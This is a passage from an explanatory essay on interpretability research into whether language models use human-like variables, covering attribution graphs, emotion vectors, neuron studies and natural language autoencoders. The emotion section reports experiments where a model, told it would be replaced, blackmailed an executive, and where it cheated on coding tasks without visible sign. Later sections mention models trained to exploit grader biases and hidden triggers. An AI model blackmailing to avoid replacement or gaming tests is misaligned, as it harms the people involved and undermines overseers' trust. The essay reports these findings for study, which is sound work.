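where *α* sets the strength. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) illustrates this with an empty square, where a push in the "mine" direction is enough to change which moves the network predicts. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later studies agree that the network first updates its picture of the board and then uses it to find the legal moves. A person would do much the same.

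Othello-GPT is a small network trained on one game, so it is weak evidence about how many human variables a language model has. It is more useful as a warning, because its variable looked alien when researchers had tried the wrong human variable, and the right one was no harder to understand.

### How to draw an attribution graph

Researchers knew from the rules of Othello which variables to look for. But for most questions people ask a chatbot, nobody has a list of the variables the model might use to reach its answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic makes attribution graphs, which map the steps that lead from one prompt to one answer.

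The method relies on a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It reads the residual stream and is trained to reproduce what the feed-forward layers would add to it, rather than to reconstruct its own input. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones. Researchers then replace the model's feed-forward layers with the transcoder, which gives them a replacement model built from features they can often label.

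The replacement is a rough copy of the original model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement picked the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, a set that excluded the easiest predictions. So when Ameisen and colleagues study a prompt, they add a correction wherever the replacement differs from the original, and they hold the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The output then matches the original's exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections.

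With attention fixed, features affect one another in a simple way. The direct contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* is

*A*_(*s*→*t*) = *a*_*s* *w*_(*s*→*t*)

where *a*_*s* is the activation of *s* and *w*_(*s*→*t*) is the strength of the connection. The total input to *t* is the sum of all the contributions it receives. Even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so a program removes the least important ones. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, at the cost of about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

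A graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why attention moved it. It also describes the replacement model, which may compute the same answer differently from the original model. So the graph is a hypothesis, and researchers have to test it by intervening on the original model.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They gave the model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". A person would first think of Texas, but a model might have memorised the answer from similar sentences.

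In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated "say a capital" features, which made the model likely to name a capital and combined with the Texas features to produce "Austin". To check this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in the original model by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital.

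They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features for California. In the original prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain if the model only had a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. Swaps also worked with places that aren't US states, but some needed the new features to be activated more strongly, so the variable may be closer to "which US state" than to "which territory".

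The swap shows that a representation of the state can determine the answer. It doesn't show how much of the original answer came from that representation, because Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The model seems to use both routes at once. People may do this too, since someone who has often heard of Austin as the capital of Texas might think of it as soon as they hear "Dallas".

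Lindsey and colleagues found another familiar variable in the model's poetry: the word it plans to rhyme with. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ended the next line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had started the second line. Suppressing these features and adding one for "green" changed the last word, but only when the researchers intervened at the line break. They found planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the transcoder may have missed the plan, or the model may not have had one.

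### The same steps in neurons

A transcoder is a second network with its own training, so the tidy categories it shows could partly come from the transcoder rather than the model being studied. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by tracing circuits through a model's own neurons.

Researchers started with subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which should continue with "does", not "do". They ran each sentence again with the subject switched between singular and plural and measured how much each neuron's activation changed. They scored each neuron by multiplying this change by the effect that a small change in the neuron would have on the choice of verb. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons and set all the others to their average activations.

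About 100 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb. With only about 200 left intact, the model preferred the right verb nearly as strongly as the full model did. Setting only those 200 to their average values removed almost all of that preference. Plurality therefore drives the choice of verb through a small part of the feed-forward layers, although attention still has to carry the information from the subject to the verb's position.

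Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas question on the version of Llama that answers instructions. Their method picked out 257 important neurons. They selected 23 of these whose automatically written descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted them into six groups:

- the word "capital"
- the word "state"
- Dallas
- Texas
- "say a capital"
- "say Austin"

These are the same groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude. Turning any group except "state" up or down changed the model's answer in ways that made sense. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for instance, made the model name another state's capital. Across 50 such questions, rescaling a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch most answers from the capital to the state.

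Two methods, applied to two companies' models, found the same steps, which is impressive. But Arora and colleagues already knew the six categories when they chose their 23 neurons, and some labels fit loosely. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". The interventions are better evidence than the labels, because a wrong label wouldn't usually predict the effect of turning the neurons down.

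### Emotion concepts in Claude

Some of the strongest results on variables about people come from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers began with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each one, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion, without using the word or a close synonym. The researchers averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed patterns that were common in unemotional text. This gave one direction, or vector, for each emotion.

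The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for more. Raising the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000 made the "terrified" vector more active in the later layers, although the user still sounded happy. The vectors also differ from one another in ways that match how people rate emotions. The pattern that accounts for the largest share of these differences (26%) correlates with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (0.81), and another correlates with their ratings of how intense it is (0.66). Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since even a simple analysis of emotion words might give similar patterns.

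In more informative steering experiments, Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, as used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had picked half the time would be picked about 77% of the time with "blissful" added and about 15% with "hostile".

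They also steered the model in a test where it works as a company's email assistant. It learns that it will soon be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final one recognised the test too often. The vectors they added or subtracted had only 5% of the typical size of the residual stream:

| Steering | How often the model blackmailed the executive |
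|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% |

Another test used programming tasks that the model couldn't complete honestly. The model cheated about 5% of the time with strong steering away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time with strong steering towards it. In one example of cheating under "desperate" steering, the model's text showed no sign of emotion, so a reader would not have known that the variable was affecting the model's answer.

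The effects of steering depend on which emotion is used, mostly in ways that people would expect. Unpleasant emotions don't all make the model behave worse: steering towards "sad" reduced blackmail, as did steering towards "happy". Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail only up to a point. With stronger steering, the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. These differences make it hard to argue that the vectors merely accompany some unrelated variable.

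Steering can also push a model far beyond its normal range. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when Anthropic fixed a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its usual maximum, the model said it was the bridge. The emotion experiments used weaker steering, and the vectors' activity without steering also supports their results. The "desperate" vector was more active in the versions of the blackmail test where the unsteered model blackmailed more often.

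The model's emotion vectors follow whichever emotion matters for the next few words, whereas a person who gets bad news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state in the model. They trained a probe that did well on held-out dialogues, but the ordinary documents that activated it most strongly had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of its training data.

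The model has one set of vectors for whoever is speaking and another for the other speaker, rather than one for itself and one for the user. It uses the same sets for fictional characters. Like Othello-GPT, which represents pieces as "mine" and "yours", the model stores a familiar fact relative to whose turn it is, so a researcher who looked only for "the user's anger" could miss it.

None of this shows that Claude feels anything. A novelist has to keep track of a character's despair to write what the character does next, but need not feel it. Sofroniew and colleagues call the patterns "functional emotions" because they affect behaviour as emotions do, and they take no position on whether the model has experiences. It is also unclear how closely the mechanism resembles a person's. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a comment from neuroscientists at Stanford, calls it debatable whether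 such work can teach us about emotion in biological brains. The steering results show that the model uses human emotion concepts, even if it computes them differently from a person.

### Predicting planets without Newton

In other cases, researchers looked for a human variable and didn't find it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newton's laws to simulate ten million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict where the planets would go next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an *R*² above 0.9999. To test whether it had learned Newton's physics, they then trained it to predict the force on a planet, giving it the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system. Someone who understands gravity could work out the rest from a few examples, but the model's predictions for the other points were poor.

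They also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and had a program search for the formula that best described its answers. Newton's law is

*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't even depend on distance. When a simpler learner had the true masses, positions and velocities to work from, the search recovered Newton's law every time.

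A formula search always returns something, even if the model's answers follow no simple rule, so the odd formulas may not reflect alien physics. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it used rules of thumb that don't carry over to new tasks. This seriously challenges the hope that a good predictor will discover the laws behind its data. It is weaker evidence that the model uses alien variables, because the rules of thumb might be familiar to humans.

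Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They gave each board position a random label, trained models on a few labelled games, and checked whether the models treated a position the same way when different moves had led to it, and whether they told different positions apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer with Othello training scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second, while one that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Other kinds of network improved on the first measure with Othello training, but all of them tended to confuse positions that allow the same next moves. When one kind, Mamba, had to predict the full board, it often got squares wrong but still recovered "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves.

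This need not contradict the probes that read Othello boards with 99% accuracy, because the two tests measure different things. The probes and interventions show that a network uses the board to predict moves, while the test with random labels shows whether it also relies on the board when it has to learn something else. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025), a survey for economists, notes that researchers have no agreed test for whether a model has learned the structure behind its data, and that different tests can give different results.

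### Kepler's ellipses

The main reply to Vafa and colleagues' work on planets is that they tested for the wrong human variable and also made the right one hard to learn. Their model read each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. At the start of training, nothing marked neighbouring positions as close, so the model had to learn this. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the model's token embeddings and found only a rough map of space (*R*² about 0.86 for each coordinate), without the accurate distances a model needs to calculate gravity.

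Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on a simpler version of the task, with one planet and coordinates as ordinary numbers. They added noise to the past positions during training so that the networks would learn to recover from small errors. They then used linear probes to look for the force and for the shape of the orbit, which Johannes Kepler had described as an ellipse decades before Newton explained why. The result depended on how many past positions the network could see:

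| Past positions | *R*² for the force | *R*² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Some school physics helps to explain this. If **r** is the planet's position and **a** its acceleration due to gravity, then over a short time step Δ*t*

**r**(*t* + Δ*t*) ≈ 2**r**(*t*) − **r**(*t* − Δ*t*) + **a**(Δ*t*)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. A network given only two positions almost has to calculate the last term, but one given a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. This also gave better predictions, because an error in one position matters less when there are 99 others.

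Liu and colleagues regard the ellipse as a lesser achievement, because a network that fits curves may fail in situations unlike its training data. But an ellipse is as human a concept as a force. A researcher who had probed only for force would have found a partial match in the 100-position network and might have concluded that its physics was strange. The reply is incomplete, because Liu and colleagues found the ellipses in their own networks, not in Vafa and colleagues' model, and used probes without interventions.

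### Looking for variables with names

Researchers found nearly all of these variables by looking for something they could already name. They took the board from the rules of Othello, the ellipse from physics textbooks, and the emotions from a list of 171 English words. That list would not have included an emotion-like state that English has no word for. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their probes have the same limit.

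Transcoders and automatic neuron descriptions need no such list, but researchers still choose which results to report. Arora and colleagues' method picked out 257 neurons, and they chose 23 of them (9%) because the descriptions made sense. The other 234 may represent familiar things that were poorly described, or things that people have no words for. Lindsey and colleagues say that their examples are "success cases" and a biased sample, and that their graphs gave useful insight on only a minority of prompts.

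The interventions are convincing for the variables that researchers tested, but they are weak evidence of how common such variables are. The Dallas experiment would have come out the same in a model with a thousand human variables and a million alien ones. The choice of variables to test can also make models look stranger than they are. Othello-GPT's board seemed hard to read until someone thought to ask whose disc was on each square, and researchers may have dismissed other variables as unreadable because nobody has tried the right familiar concept.

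## How much of a language model can be described in human terms?

To measure how much of a model people can describe, researchers have to count how many of its parts they understand, without hand-picking the parts. The first such counts, in 2023, were so low that most of the field gave up on interpreting neurons. Counts from 2026 are far higher, partly because models and tools have improved and partly because researchers now count different things.

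### Why researchers gave up on neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. The most famous example, in an image-recognition network called InceptionV1, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed no easier to interpret. In 2023 Anthropic's researchers scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata recalls that a project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in 2023, by its most generous measure. Cammarata now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

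The usual explanation was superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A layer with *d* activations has room for only *d* directions at right angles to one another. In a space with thousands of dimensions, however, even two random directions are nearly at right angles. The cosine of the angle between them is typically around 1/√*d*, or 0.016 when *d* is 4,096. If *k* other features are active at full strength, their small overlaps add up like random errors, so reading off one feature gives a signal of 1 with noise of about

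√(*k*/*d*)

The noise is a tolerable 0.16 when 100 other features are active, but it is as large as the signal when 4,000 are, so superposition works only if few features are active at a time. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a network that Anthropic trained to remember 400 features with 30 neurons, too few for each feature to have its own.

If a network has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes having more features than neurons from having neurons that respond to several features. Suppose plurality adds 1 to each of two neurons, while "in Texas" adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. Both neurons respond to both features, yet there are only two features and their directions are at right angles. A neuron that responds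 to several features is therefore weak evidence that a network has more features than neurons.

Sparse autoencoders were the natural response to superposition because they are designed to find many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

### What the autoencoders left out

Autoencoders gave researchers many features they could label, but lost a lot of what the models were using. According to *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024), replacing the residual stream at a single layer with a reconstruction from the best autoencoders of the time usually made the model as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits means inserting autoencoders at several layers, which could make the predictions even worse.

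Published scores had made the loss look small because, according to Bushnaq, most papers reported it on a linear scale. On that scale, a rise in prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 looks the same as one from 4.5 to 5.0, though it is much worse. The last improvements take the most computing power, and they may depend on most of the model's features. Leo Gao largely agreed, and proposed also scoring autoencoders on whether people can explain exactly when each feature is active. Neel Nanda agreed too, but said that converting errors into computing power is difficult.

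The features didn't always stand for a single concept either. Claflin argues in *Feature Integration Spaces* that autoencoders consistently fail to remove polysemanticity, even when their reconstructions are good. Korznikov and colleagues' tests on artificial data also suggest this.

Treating a direction as a concept is also a problem, because a label such as "Texas" could be right when the direction is added at one strength and wrong at another. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single direction that steers a language model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly one adds it. Hewitt also found pairs of directions that each steer towards one task on their own but towards an unrelated one when added together. Hewitt trained these directions to behave this way, so the ones that models normally use may have more consistent effects.

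### Most neurons have one main job

In most recent language models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative. If *x* is the residual stream at one token (after rescaling), the activation is

*a* = SiLU(*g* · *x*) × (*u* · *x*)

and the neuron adds *a* times a fixed list of numbers, *w*, to the stream. The lists *g*, *u* and *w* come from training. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squashes large negative ones to nearly zero, so the first factor works as a gate. When the gate is open, the second factor decides whether the neuron adds *w* or subtracts it. Each sign of the activation is called a pole, and the two poles can respond to quite different text.

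Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Counting neurons instead of poles would give a lower figure. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would have one main job in only 81% of neurons, and the two jobs would often be different. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, and so about 3.3 million poles, which means that researchers don't yet understand between 65,000 and 130,000 of them. These poles might represent familiar things that nobody has recognised yet, or they might represent alien concepts.

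Cammarata thinks that most of the apparent mess in neurons comes from how they develop during training. One neuron started by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two triggers that seem unrelated. Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches.

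Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with design changes that engineers had since introduced to help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were at work, the smallest should have combined unrelated things in single neurons, but they used broader categories instead. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. This is a fairly human way to save space, since people also say "car" when they don't need to distinguish a hatchback from an estate.

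The older figure, 1.7%, came from a different model, with worse tools and a different standard, so the rise to 90% doesn't measure progress on one test. Cammarata calls the essay informal and treats the 90% as a rough indication, since it depends on the threshold for "one thing".

A model could have clean neurons and still have superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not in the neurons. It is more necessary in the stream because, in Llama 3.1 8B for example, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream that holds only 4,096 numbers per token. Linsefors thinks superposition in the neurons as well would add too much noise, and that correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worthwhile. If this is right, the 2023 researchers were right about crowding but looked for it in the wrong place. It would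 also explain why a model can have readable neurons while its residual stream still needs an autoencoder or a similar tool to interpret it.

### Predicting when a neuron will fire

People can nearly always think of some label for the passages that activate a neuron most strongly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, tested whether such labels predict anything. The study used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which the feed-forward part of each layer consists of many small blocks called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, and one further expert is always on.

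They first tested how many activations the model needs. At each token, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. If the loss had started at 2, the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token would have fallen from 13.5% to 12.8%. This test measures how concentrated the model's activity is, but it doesn't show that anyone understands the remaining activations.

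The figure leaves out the expert that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when that expert's neurons are included. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss. The activity is still concentrated, though less than the original figure suggests. Larger models also need more neurons per token, which makes a full explanation longer, whether or not each part is readable.

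Tigges and colleagues had AI agents investigate individual neurons and write descriptions of them. Another model, the judge, then used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was right 95% of the time, but it only had to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, the description "places in the western United States" might do nearly as well as "Colorado", because few random passages mention Utah or Nevada. A test that included passages about Utah would be harder and would better show whether the neuron's category matches ours.

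Their simulation test was more demanding. Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions worse. The judge used the description to guess the neuron's activation at each token where it fired strongly, and the researchers measured how much of the damage these guesses undid. The guesses undid 73% of the damage that perfect guesses could have undone. For example, if switching a neuron off raised the loss by 0.010, and perfect guesses could have undone 0.008 of that, the judge's guesses would have undone about 0.006. A vague description would do badly on this test because it wouldn't help the judge guess how strongly the neuron fires at each token.

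This is good evidence that the descriptions capture much of what strong activations do. But the judge simulates one neuron at a time and leaves the rest of the model intact, and small errors in a million neurons could add up to a much larger one. The equivalent of Bushnaq's test for autoencoders would be to simulate all the neurons at once and see how well the model still works.

### What a neuron adds

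All these tests start from the text that makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked instead at what a neuron contributes once it has fired. They used a tool called the J-lens, which estimates how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the model's later output, averages this over many texts, and uses the result to list the words that the activations favour. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) point out that very noisy estimates at some positions in the text can spoil the average, and they describe an improved version.

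One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires for questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The program is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". The neuron looks polysemantic if judged only by its inputs, and an automatic description of when it fires didn't include the name.

In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This can't be compared directly with Cammarata's 90%, because Shone and Dunlap look at what a neuron adds on each occasion, while Cammarata looks at whether the things that activate each pole belong together. The "John" neuron does well on the first measure even though the things that activate it include a hacking tool and an apostle, which share no sensible category. A neuron's output is probably the better guide to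 whether the model uses human variables, because the later layers receive only what the neuron adds. In this case that is the name "John", which is a familiar variable.

The J-lens describes everything in words, though. If a neuron added something that English has no word for, the lens might return loosely related words, or a coherent set of words that failed to capture it. So the 1% figure is better evidence against arbitrary mixtures than against unfamiliar concepts.

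Shone and Dunlap also addressed two other reasons for giving up on neurons. The first was that representations seem to change from layer to layer, but they found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The second was that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed that one usually has to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but found that these neurons generally have readable meanings related to the fact.

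### What counts as one job?

Anyone can give a neuron a single job by describing the job broadly enough. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead describes a system that splits each neuron's activations into clusters and describes each cluster separately. In one example, a neuron has one cluster for causation and another for the use of prepositions. A linguist might see these as two jobs, or as one job related to how phrases connect. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "tornado" mode, and those two are easy to link as well.

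Cammarata replies that the exact count matters little, and that the important question is why things share a neuron. If a neuron's response to "do it yourself" grew out of its response to "diy", the two belong together in a way that cat faces and car fronts don't. This is reasonable when somebody has watched the neuron develop. An explanation thought up after seeing the finished neuron deserves less trust, because people are very good at finding connections between things.

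Tigges and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by looking at circuits. They trace which earlier neurons activate a neuron and which later ones use its output, then group the neuron's activations into "modes" according to these connections. Most neurons have one mode or one dominant mode. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic, but the modes are usually few enough to list. If each mode can be described, a neuron with several is harder to study but can still be understood in human terms.

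In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent simplicity came from the router, which sends each expert only certain tokens. A neuron that would respond to both poetry and tax law looks simple if its expert never receives the poetry. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. Even if the router also makes neurons look simpler there, people could still describe a neuron together with its router, as long as they could also describe how the router chooses experts.

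### Weak activations and rare text

The neuron studies are most convincing about strong activations. Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations and below the 3rd, and that descriptions of the neurons also work best there. The many weaker activations each have a small effect, but they may still matter. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, variables that were rare or hard to compute left weaker traces even when the network used them perfectly.

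A small rise in average loss doesn't rule out serious damage. Suppose again that a model's loss goes from 2 to 2.058. The model might have become slightly worse at predicting every token, or it might predict 99% of tokens as well as before but give the correct token a probability about 330 times lower on the other 1%. Bushnaq similarly argues that someone who destroyed 95% of the circuits in a strong model like GPT-4 might hardly notice on common text, because the remaining 5% could still get the most common predictions roughly right.

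Cammarata found that a neuron's weak activations are mostly for topics related to its main one. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to people around him. Some of the Titanic neuron's seemingly unrelated activations turned out to be predictions that the next word would be "boat", which the tool had missed because it analyzed only earlier text. These examples make it less likely that weak activations represent alien concepts, but there are only a few.

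The choice of text matters as much as the strength of the activation. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that the value of an explanation shows in unfamiliar situations, and calls for tests on gibberish, malicious prompts, "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely, and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. The post also proposes checking whether an explanation of a model's behaviour tells us more than the prompt alone does. Work from 2021, cited by Shone and Dunlap, had already found that the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset.

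Two results partly answer this objection. Tigges and colleagues' descriptions could be used to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens, so the descriptions work beyond the examples that the agents had seen. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap studied models that had been trained further to have hidden or harmful behaviours. The new behaviours reused functions that neurons already had, and looking at the neurons helped an auditor find the behaviours. If unusual behaviour generally reuses existing functions, descriptions based on ordinary text will cover more than the objection suggests. Neither result shows how the neurons respond to gibberish.

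### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully breaking models down into parts that people can interpret. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One newer method translates a whole list of activations into a few paragraphs of English without first breaking it into parts.

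Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two modified copies of the model they want to study. They take the residual stream *h* at one token, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way up. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives *h* in place of one of the tokens in its prompt and writes an explanation *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only *z* and has to produce a list of numbers *ĥ* that is as close to *h* as possible. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of

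‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

Both copies can be trained without anyone labeling what *h* means. The reconstructor learns from the size and direction of its errors. The verbalizer learns by trial and error, getting a higher reward for explanations that lead to better reconstructions.

This formula doesn't require *z* to be English. To get readable text, the researchers first train the verbalizer on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of what a language model might be considering at a given point in a passage. They also penalise it for drifting too far from its earlier way of writing. In early experiments without the summaries, the text in some runs became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving.

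The score is the share of variation explained, calculated as 1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation). It is about 0.3–0.4 after the summaries and 0.6–0.8 after full training.

The explanations can help researchers find the cause of a model's unexpected behavior. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Russian appeared in its explanations well before the answer began, and before any obvious clue in the prompt. This led researchers to training data in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

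In another test, AI agents had to find out why a model behaved oddly. Its developers had secretly trained it to exploit supposed biases of its grading system, such as a bias toward recipes with chocolate. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause without seeing any of the model's training data. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic text had features for individual biases, including the one toward chocolate, but none for the idea of a biased grader, which explained them all. When the researchers applied the natural language autoencoder at a later layer, its output didn't mention the grader either.

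### Does readable text mean a readable state?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the verbalizer had learned a private code in which, say, the order of the paragraphs carries the information. They paraphrased the explanations, shuffled the points and translated the text into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

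They also edited explanations to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. For the rhyme about the carrot, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house", ran the old and new texts through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations. When they added it strongly enough, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although some of the lines were strange. In a second experiment, the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model gave even numbers when asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made it give odd numbers more often. The edit didn't name odd numbers as the answer, so the explanation had captured something that the model used to choose.

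However, many details in the explanations are false. For a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Broad themes are right more often than details, and claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more reliable. Researchers can check claims about the passage by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model is computing that way.

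Accurate reconstruction has another weakness as evidence of human concepts, because the reconstructor is a copy of the model. Suppose that passages about Korean history always activate some alien variable. The verbalizer can write "Korean court history", and reading those words may activate the same variable in the reconstructor. The reconstruction will be excellent, but a person who reads the explanation will learn only the topic. Explanations sometimes quote the original passage word for word, which is one way to get a good score like this. But they must do more than quote, since they mentioned a biased grader even for prompts that didn't.

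A model may also be unable to put some of its state into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which the model can't describe but other methods might detect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* found that the representations a model can report are accompanied by a much larger amount of automatic processing. That processing need not be alien, since people can't report how they recognise a face either, but a method that relies on the model's ability to put things into words may miss it.

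A score of 0.6–0.8 leaves 20–40% of the variation unexplained. Some of that may be noise, and some may be familiar detail that didn't fit into 500 tokens. Length matters, because the reconstructions became much worse when the researchers cut explanations to two or three sentences. It would help to know what happens with 5,000 tokens. If the score kept rising towards 1, most of the missing part was probably detail. If it levelled off well below 1, it would be worth searching the remainder for concepts that English lacks.

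## Where do models compute in ways people do not?

The parts of a model that nobody has described could contain almost anything, so it is more informative to look at computations that researchers have at least partly worked out and that differ from what people do. Arithmetic is a good place to start because most people can say exactly how they learned it.

### Adding 36 and 59

The school method for 36 + 59 is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and add the tens. Anthropic's researchers drew an attribution graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to the same problem and found two parallel paths. On one path, features for numbers of about the right size lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the other, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to "the sum ends in 5". Both paths support 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92. The rough estimate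 can be off by up to four without changing the answer, because the next candidates, 85 and 105, are ten away.

Part of this is familiar. The model has memorised the sums of single digits, as many people have. But neither path carries a 1.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. But they traced this longer prompt and found the same two paths as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them through a separate process. Asking a model how it thinks is therefore a poor way to find out whether it thinks like a person. People also give wrong accounts of their own thinking, though someone who adds on paper has a written record of the carried 1.

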